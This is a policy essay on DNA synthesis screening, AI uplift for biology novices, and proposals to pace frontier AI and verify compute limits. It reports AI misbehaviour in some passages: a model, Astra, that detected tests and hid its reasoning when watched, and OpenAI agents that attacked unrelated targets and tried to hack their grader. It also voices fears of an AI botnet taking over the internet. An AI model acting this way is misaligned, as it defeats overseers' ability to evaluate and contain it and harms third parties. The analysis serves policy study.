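The cost of screening looks modest. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, cite an estimate for the UK of about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a similar ratio in the United States. The ratio depends on how likely an attack is, which nobody knows. But some screening software is free, so the benefit doesn't have to be very large to justify the expense.

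### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A *benchtop synthesiser* is a machine that makes DNA on the customer's own premises. It saves researchers the wait for a delivery, but it bypasses the outside company that would have checked the order. If 50 companies supply a country's laboratories and 1,000 laboratories then buy a machine each, the number of places that can make DNA rises from 50 to 1,050.

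The new US policy deals well with new machines by requiring them to refuse any job that a verified screening service hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. If five services handle all the requests, officials mainly have to test those services and make sure that manufacturers build the machines properly, which is a much smaller task than inspecting 1,000 laboratories.

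For machines already in use, the policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buybacks but doesn't require them to, according to 王. If owners replaced a seventh of the remaining old machines each year, about a third would still be running after seven years. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesisers. That gap seems inexpensive to close because there are so few manufacturers.

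### How much AI helps a novice

Screening matters more if AI is increasing the number of people who could misuse DNA once they had it. The best evidence on this is the laboratory trial that Ben_N cited, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and to AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI.

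The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The participants had objectives and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, and the people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

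The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Share completing all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

AI made no significant difference to whether participants completed the whole process, and both groups did far worse than anyone had predicted. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also grew them about six days sooner, and tended to get further through the steps of each task even when they didn't finish.

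The trial found no significant effect, but this does not show that AI had no effect. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. If that applied to the whole path to a weapon, which the trial did not test, AI would have increased the number of capable novices by about 40%, and probably by no more than 160%. That increase would be unwelcome but far smaller than the tenfold jumps in the N-actor table.

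### Why exam scores can mislead

Written tests had made AI models look much more dangerous. By the time of the trial, leading models were beating experts on tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. Ben_N notes that an early version of GPT-5.5 later scored 52% on one such test, the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than any human expert who had taken it.

Experts usually write the questions in these tests, using technical language. A novice may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

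AI helps novices much more when the task is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a long virology exercise, on which novices with and without AI scored about the same. Everyone received the key scientific paper for that exercise, which suggests that much of AI's value there would have come from finding the right source.

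A lack of tacit knowledge, the manual skill that people learn by practice, is the usual explanation for the gap between results on screen and in the lab, and it may explain the gap only partly. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. If bad advice held the novices back, better models could help them more, even if those models can't teach manual skills.

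It is risky to apply the trial's result to the models of late 2026, because for most of the trial the participants had models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the end. There seems to be no published trial of similar size with newer models, and any such trial will cover models that have since been overtaken, because it takes eight weeks in the laboratory and months of analysis. The participants may also have been worse at using AI than a determined person would be. But the trial supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Screening acts at that stage, so it is useful however much newer models turn out to help.

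### When AI designs the sequence

Screening doesn't depend on which model an attacker uses, but AI can still affect how well it works. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that, working only on a computer, they had used AI tools to design altered versions of known dangerous proteins. Screening software that looked for resemblance to known threats missed many of the altered versions.

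The team shared its findings with the software's makers before publishing and worked with them on improvements. The updated tools caught far more of the designs but still missed a small share. Since nobody made the proteins, the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful. The team also withheld the most sensitive data from the public and arranged for an independent body to share it with vetted researchers.

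The speed of the fix is fairly encouraging. Improving a few screening programs took months, whereas a new law would have taken years, and every provider that installs the update benefits. But any fix may not last long. Gammack expects comparison with known threats to become less reliable as AI designs look less like anything in nature. The new US policy has NIST run regular mock attacks on screening services, which should reveal some weaknesses before anyone exploits them. NTI's proposed bill would have Commerce review its rules every two years, which is acceptable for deciding who must screen but far too slow for updating the tests. Monrad and colleagues, who have campaigned for screening for years, say they would give it lower priority if it stopped being robust.

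### Why physical inputs can stay scarce

Anyone can copy a model's weights at almost no cost, and each copy works as well as the original. But synthetic DNA has to come from a company or a synthesis machine, and a company needs an address to ship it to. The spread of a better open-weight model doesn't create more DNA suppliers. For that reason, RAND's economic model of counterproliferation recommends guarding inputs like this. Ben_N adds that such controls still work if models are open or their safeguards fail.

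The screening workload also grows slowly as more people try to misuse synthetic DNA. Suppose providers handle a million orders a year and ten come from people who want to do harm. If the number of such people rises to 100, providers have to screen 1,000,090 orders instead of a million, while the work of an agency that investigates suspects one at a time would grow tenfold.

Screening solves the problem of cost, but risk still grows with the number of attackers. As in the N-actor formula, ten times as many attackers get ten times as many orders through unless providers cut the share they miss to a tenth of its current level.

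Coverage is the more urgent weakness. If 95% of providers screen perfectly but an attacker knows which ones don't, the attacker can order from those. Monrad and colleagues therefore want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which providers might let an order through. This is one of the better cases for secrecy in AI and biosecurity policy, because a government can publish the duty to screen while keeping each provider's test results confidential. Secrecy can't replace coverage, though, because secrets about a whole industry tend to leak. The American policy leaves out private buyers and the EU's rules are still a proposal, so coverage at the end of 2026 depends heavily on providers choosing to screen.

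Other control points could catch what DNA screening misses. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on companies that do experiments for hire, automated laboratories, and suppliers of biological materials, including live pathogens. It also wants better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. A supplier might dismiss one odd request, but someone who combined reports from different suppliers could see that the same person had made three, and would have a reason to ask questions. Combining reports would raise privacy problems, especially if innocent researchers couldn't find out why they were under suspicion.

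Cyberattacks have no equivalent input that suppliers could screen. A hacker needs a computer and an internet connection, which billions of people have. The nearest counterpart is repairing software, which protects the target without identifying the attacker. Ben_N warns that physical controls may also fail in biology one day, if the path to a catastrophe becomes cheap, local and hard to detect. The laboratory trial suggests that this was a long way off in 2025, since most novices given free use of a laboratory for eight weeks couldn't finish the work.

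### Measures that work whoever the attacker is

Some attacks may get past every control point, and control points don't apply to natural pandemics. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University whom 王 quotes, calls screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Toner's list of uses for an adaptation buffer also includes disease monitoring and treatments that work against many pathogens. A government can develop all of these without knowing who might attack or what AI they might use.

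Early detection is valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If infections double every five days, noticing an outbreak 30 days earlier means facing one sixty-fourth as many cases. American health officials launched a national system for testing sewage in September 2020, and it had more than 400 sites by February 2022. Such systems mostly look for known pathogens. Finding an unfamiliar one requires reading all the genetic material in a sample, which is more expensive.

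*Protective equipment* is the quickest to prepare. A good respirator filters out airborne particles whatever pathogen they carry, so it would work even against a new one. If each infected person would normally infect three others, respirators that cut transmission by 60% and better ventilation that cuts the remainder by 30% would lower that number to 0.84 on average, and the outbreak would shrink. 3M doubled its global output of respirators within about two months in early 2020, yet many hospitals still ran short that spring. A government that wants enough respirators on the first day of an outbreak has to buy them beforehand and replace the disposable ones every five years or so.

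*Vaccines* take longest. The first Covid-19 vaccines won emergency approval about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, a record by a wide margin. An international coalition, CEPI, wants to cut this to 100 days. But in that time, an unchecked outbreak that doubles every five days would double 20 times, growing about a millionfold. Detection and protective equipment would therefore have to slow the outbreak until even a very fast vaccine was ready. Factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine take years to build, and researchers have pursued a universal flu vaccine for decades.

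When there are many capable actors, general measures are more valuable than specific ones. Ten groups might choose ten different pathogens. A vaccine stockpiled against one would not protect people from the other nine, but the same respirators would help against any that spread through the air.

Except for respirators, all of this takes longer than the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured for hacking, so governments have to start when they get a credible forecast. In biology, they have had one since OpenAI's warning in February 2025, 22 months ago. That was long enough to build a sewage-testing network like the American one and to fill a warehouse with respirators several times over. The US screening policy will take full effect in October 2027, 32 months after the warning.

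## Slowing the frontier: bans, agreed limits and the response of other states

A government that needs more time to prepare its defences could make the leading developers slow down, so that dangerous capabilities appear later.

Suppose a closed model will first have a dangerous capability in 12 months, and open-weight models will match it five months later. If the leaders take six months longer, the capability becomes widely available in month 23 instead of month 17. Slowing the leaders delays the followers only if the followers depend on them, whether by distilling their models, copying their methods or learning from them what is possible. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that limits on American companies alone would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies draw on would be less capable.

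Holding back the spread of a new capability, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, delays when other actors get it but not when the first developer builds it, so defenders can use it before attackers do. Slowing the frontier delays the building itself, which gives defenders extra months but leaves them to prepare with weaker tools. Its advantages are that the rule has to bind only a few companies with enormous data centres, and that the model can't be stolen before it is built.

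A slowdown targets the frontier, so it does nothing about capabilities that have already spread. Rodriguez points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, people could still use today's. That is reassuring for hospitals and businesses, but it also means hackers could keep using GLM-5.3.

### Why companies ask for a rule

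In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "pace" automated AI research, in which AI systems develop better ones, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also want governments to prepare for pacing first, through measures that would do little harm if fears about automated research proved exaggerated.

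The signatories wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI's release of its model Astra illustrates this pressure. Rodriguez reports that the company paused its largest training run for a few weeks because Astra was so good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway.

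A rule that binds everyone would remove the disadvantage of pausing first. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries had paused too, according to the findings in an earlier bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

### A ban and a speed limit

On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, announced that they would introduce a bill to permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a new cabinet-level agency would enforce the ban, remove dangerous capabilities from other models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Violators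 could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty".

Later that month, the head of Anthropic made a milder proposal, to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

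His plan has three steps, which don't have to happen in strict order:

- *Embedded evaluators*: each frontier company gives an outside team ongoing access like an employee's, so that it can check training as well as finished models.
- *Democratic coordination*: companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- *Global coordination*: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

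Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately. Agreed limits on progress would need government help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Amodei describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*.

| | Sanders and Casar | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
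| Whom it binds | Any person or entity | Anthropic by its own promise, then other frontier companies, then other countries if possible |
| What officials or evaluators measure | Whether a system matches people across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Safety practices and the rate of progress, especially AI's improvement of AI |
| Who checks | A new federal agency | Outside evaluators inside each company |
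| When the limit ends | Never for the ban. The pause ends once the agency is running and has clear rules and reviews | When a developer has taken adequate time over safety and evaluators confirm it |

The bill's definition of superintelligence could cover models that already exist. It includes any system that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Leading models already beat experts on some written tests, so a strict regulator might decide that they qualify. The agency could then have a closed model deleted from its developer's servers, but it could not recover copies of an open-weight model.

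The pause is hard to assess because the summary doesn't define "advanced AI development" or give a compute threshold. The pause also has no end date. The United States hurried to create the Department of Homeland Security after the attacks of September 2001, but the department didn't absorb most of its agencies until March 2003. If an AI agency took as long to set up, the pause would last about a year and a half, and a president or Congress could prolong it by leaving the agency without a leader or a budget.

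Amodei's plan is more flexible, but the quantity it would limit is harder to measure. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Four reasonable comparisons support him, putting GLM-5.2's lag anywhere from 3.4 to about 7 months. A rule requiring developers to advance at half their usual speed would lead to disputes about what that speed was.

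A limit on computation is easier to check but only partly slows progress. Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and better methods make each operation three times as productive, for a combined yearly gain of 12-fold. If a treaty froze computation at its present level, only the threefold gain from better methods would remain, and twelve months of normal progress would take about 27 months (12 × ln 12 / ln 3). The real delay might be longer, because researchers need computation to find better methods, or shorter, if AI finds them much faster than people have.

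In November, Amodei (2026) used *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to ask for a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier more generally. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Anthropic had suggested in June that such rules cover developers who meet certain criteria, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* gives as more than 10^25 FLOP of training and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending.

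### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's September essay within two days, but neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed it. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax". A Chinese government spokesperson rejected the proposal as unfair and an attempt to hold back Chinese competition, according to KIOS's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026).

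President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the talks, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Xi was more cautious, saying that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

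The US and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the next exchange would take place by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the same account from the Chinese side.

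The summit produced no binding limit on what either country may build, and there seems to have been none since. The accord that Trump and six American companies signed on 29 September doesn't limit the pace of development either, and at the signing Trump said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins". The accord calls for audits, outside evaluations and oversight by a committee of each company's board. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the text allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

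An incident channel is still useful. If an American model escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, a quick message might keep Beijing from treating the attack as deliberate. The channel could also carry warnings about stolen weights or a new method of attack. But it works after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't let either country see what the other is training.

The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, wants Washington to use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and to prepare ways of verifying them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a largely Chinese report with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, also calls for coordinated verification, so that countries can check and compare safety commitments. The report states that it does not represent any country's position. It defines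 frontier AI by capability rather than by a fixed amount of computation, and a treaty written that way would be hard for inspectors to enforce.

### Looking for large data centres

A limit on frontier training is easier to verify than a limit on use because training requires much more equipment. Suppose a chip performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. A run of 10^26 FLOP then needs about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site draws about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. Someone running Kimi K3.1 Pro on 64 chips would need about 124 years to do the same amount of computation.

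Inspectors could find such sites through satellite images, electricity contracts and records of chip sales, then count the chips and compare the total with the owner's declaration. At first, they would need only a few governments to cooperate. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would cover about 90%. By contrast, monitoring everyone who uses a downloaded model would mean checking thousands of small servers in countries that had signed no agreement.

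Counting chips doesn't show what they are being used for. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks just like one answering users' questions. The New Indian Express compares this problem with arms control. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Amodei's model for a speed limit on AI is SALT, the American and Soviet talks that capped missiles, which satellites could count.

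Private use inside a laboratory is therefore the hardest part to control. A company could stop releasing models, convince the public that it had paused, and keep using an unreleased model to build a better one. Amodei worries most about this process, and a rule on releases would not affect it. A limit would have to cover internal work, and inspectors would need records of which jobs ran on which chips. They could check the records by rerunning parts of a few randomly chosen jobs.

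Embedded evaluators could do this without waiting for a treaty. They could also talk to staff and notice if a project disappeared from the official list. Anthropic has started working with some, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, largely to protect trade secrets. Chinese companies would presumably be even less willing to admit American evaluators, so an international version would need inspectors both countries trusted, or equipment that reported how chips were used without revealing the model.

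Like chip tracking, this kind of verification suits a limit on the next frontier model, but hidden sites and falling computing needs would weaken it over time.

### Whether followers catch up

If the leaders stop and the followers don't, the lag shrinks. Suppose the leaders pause for a year when the capability is 12 months away for closed models and 17 months away for open-weight ones. The followers, who are five months behind, catch up in month 5. If they can only copy, they then have to wait for the leaders, who resume in month 12 and reach the capability in month 24. Open-weight models get it in month 29 at the latest, or sooner if the lag stays short, so the pause delays wide access by 7 to 12 months.

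If the followers can keep advancing at the leaders' former speed, they reach the capability in month 17, as they would have without the pause. The leaders have then given up their lead without delaying the followers, and defenders have lost the five months in which only closed models would have had the capability. At half that speed, the followers would need until month 29 on their own, so the leaders would still get there first.

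The evidence is mixed on which case is closer to the truth. GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits suggests that Chinese developers can make at least some progress independently, but they have far fewer chips. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and will keep it unless they make it easier for China to catch up. Amodei therefore wants to combine the slowdown with chip controls, better security and action against distillation.

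Critics see a contradiction in asking China to cooperate while trying to keep it behind. The New Indian Express describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between two players. The result depends on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control of AI, and uncertainty about whether there is anything to win. Both players may pause willingly, both may race, or both may want to pause but not trust each other. In the fourth outcome, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. The newspaper interprets Amodei's essay as assuming Subversion, and reports that in the model Subversion ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips.

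A rough example shows how fear of disaster and access to chips both affect whether the laggard sprints. Suppose it values winning at 100 and a loss of control at −300. If sprinting gives a 30% chance of winning and a 5% chance of disaster, the expected gain is 30 − 15 = 15, so it sprints. Chip controls that cut its chance of winning to 20% leave a gain of 5, and it still sprints. If its chance of winning stayed at 30% but it believed the chance of disaster was 12%, it would expect to lose 6 and would stop. Very strict chip controls could also stop it, by pushing its chance of winning below 15%, but evidence of danger may be easier to supply. Sharing details of the Hugging Face incident with Chinese experts might do more for a slowdown than another round of sanctions.

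There is also a dispute about whether that incident supports slowing down. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, blame people for it, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test properly. Any organisation can improve its containment without waiting for the frontier to slow, and that is worth doing first. But it doesn't answer Amodei's concern that each such mistake does more harm as models improve.

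### Who would hold the power

Limits on development would give a lot of power to whoever wrote and enforced them. An antitrust exemption would let the largest companies agree on how fast to move, but they might also agree on rules that kept newcomers out. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to acquire regulation for their own benefit, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper Global Times made the same complaint about countries, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony" in technology.

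A slowdown could also weaken the leaders, since it gives smaller companies time to catch up, and thresholds such as Anthropic's would exempt most of them. The danger to competition is greater if the leaders may keep using their best models privately while nobody else may build comparable ones. Such a company could sell better software, trade on better forecasts and hire away its rivals' staff for as long as the limit lasted. Limits on internal use would therefore protect competition as well as safety. It would also help if a public agency, rather than the companies, set the limits and published its reasons.

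The Sanders and Casar bill gives the power to a public agency, which creates a different risk. If the armed forces or intelligence services could continue work that was illegal for everyone else, the state alone would have the most capable AI. The sponsors' summary mentions no such exemption. Their ban applies to any "person or entity", and the final text would need to state that this includes the government.

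### States that lose access

Other countries may not accept limits that leave them dependent on the United States or China. Woodward and Rogoyski call those two "producer states" and nearly every other country a "dependent state". When Washington's letter led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that a dependent state can lose its access within days, however good its relations with the producer.

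*Sovereign AI* is AI that a country can build or run without another country's permission. If frontier models become important for protecting power grids and hospitals, governments have reason to want it. But the need may be less urgent than it sounds. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-run attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as missing updates and default passwords, which a country can fix without a frontier model.

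Most countries cannot afford the most ambitious form of sovereignty. By Woodward and Rogoyski's figures, the cost of training a frontier model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a government that matched the leaders once would need 8 to 43 times as much money to do it again three years later.

Matching an older model is much cheaper than matching the newest one. A country with a tenth of the leaders' budget can match their current models once the cost has fallen tenfold, which takes about two years if costs fall threefold a year and about 11 months if they fall 13-fold. A model that old might be good enough for checking government software or running a health service. A country shut out of the frontier can therefore still become a capable actor later, so any agreement on limits would have to include its government.

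Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries combine several cheaper measures: negotiate guaranteed access, run models on their own servers, pool computing with neighbours, train and keep skilled people, and improve basic security. Pooling is the easiest of these to combine with a slowdown, because ten countries that share one laboratory add one developer to the negotiations instead of ten.

They also recommend open-weight models as a hedge, but warn that these are more politically exposed, as well as more capable, than people commonly assume. The best ones are Chinese, so Washington could punish companies that use them, and Beijing could stop its developers from publishing new ones. A country would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but every month without a new release would put it another month behind.

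China has good reasons to let its companies keep publishing model weights. Its government wants AI in 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030, and free models make that cheaper. Export controls limit how many chips Chinese companies can buy, so they would struggle to serve the whole world from their own data centres, but foreign users of open weights can run the models on their own chips. Each time the United States cuts off access, models that nobody can switch off become more attractive. Countries that build their services on Chinese models may also be more willing to adopt Chinese standards.

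Beijing's reasons for restricting open-weight models become stronger as the models improve. Criminals can use an open-weight hacking tool against Chinese banks as easily as American ones, and rivals can study whatever a Chinese laboratory publishes. While American closed models are ahead, Chinese releases give the United States little it doesn't already have. If an American pause let Chinese developers take the lead, each release would help rivals catch up, and Beijing might decide to stop the best models from being released. A slowdown in the United States could therefore reduce the supply of open weights, which would limit misuse but leave states that depend on them with fewer choices.

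Guaranteed access could make limits easier for those states to accept. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. A similar AI agreement might guarantee countries the use of hosted frontier models, with notice and a right of appeal before any cut-off, if they agreed not to train models using more than a set amount of computation. After June 2026, few governments would rely on such a promise unless it also bound the US Commerce Department.
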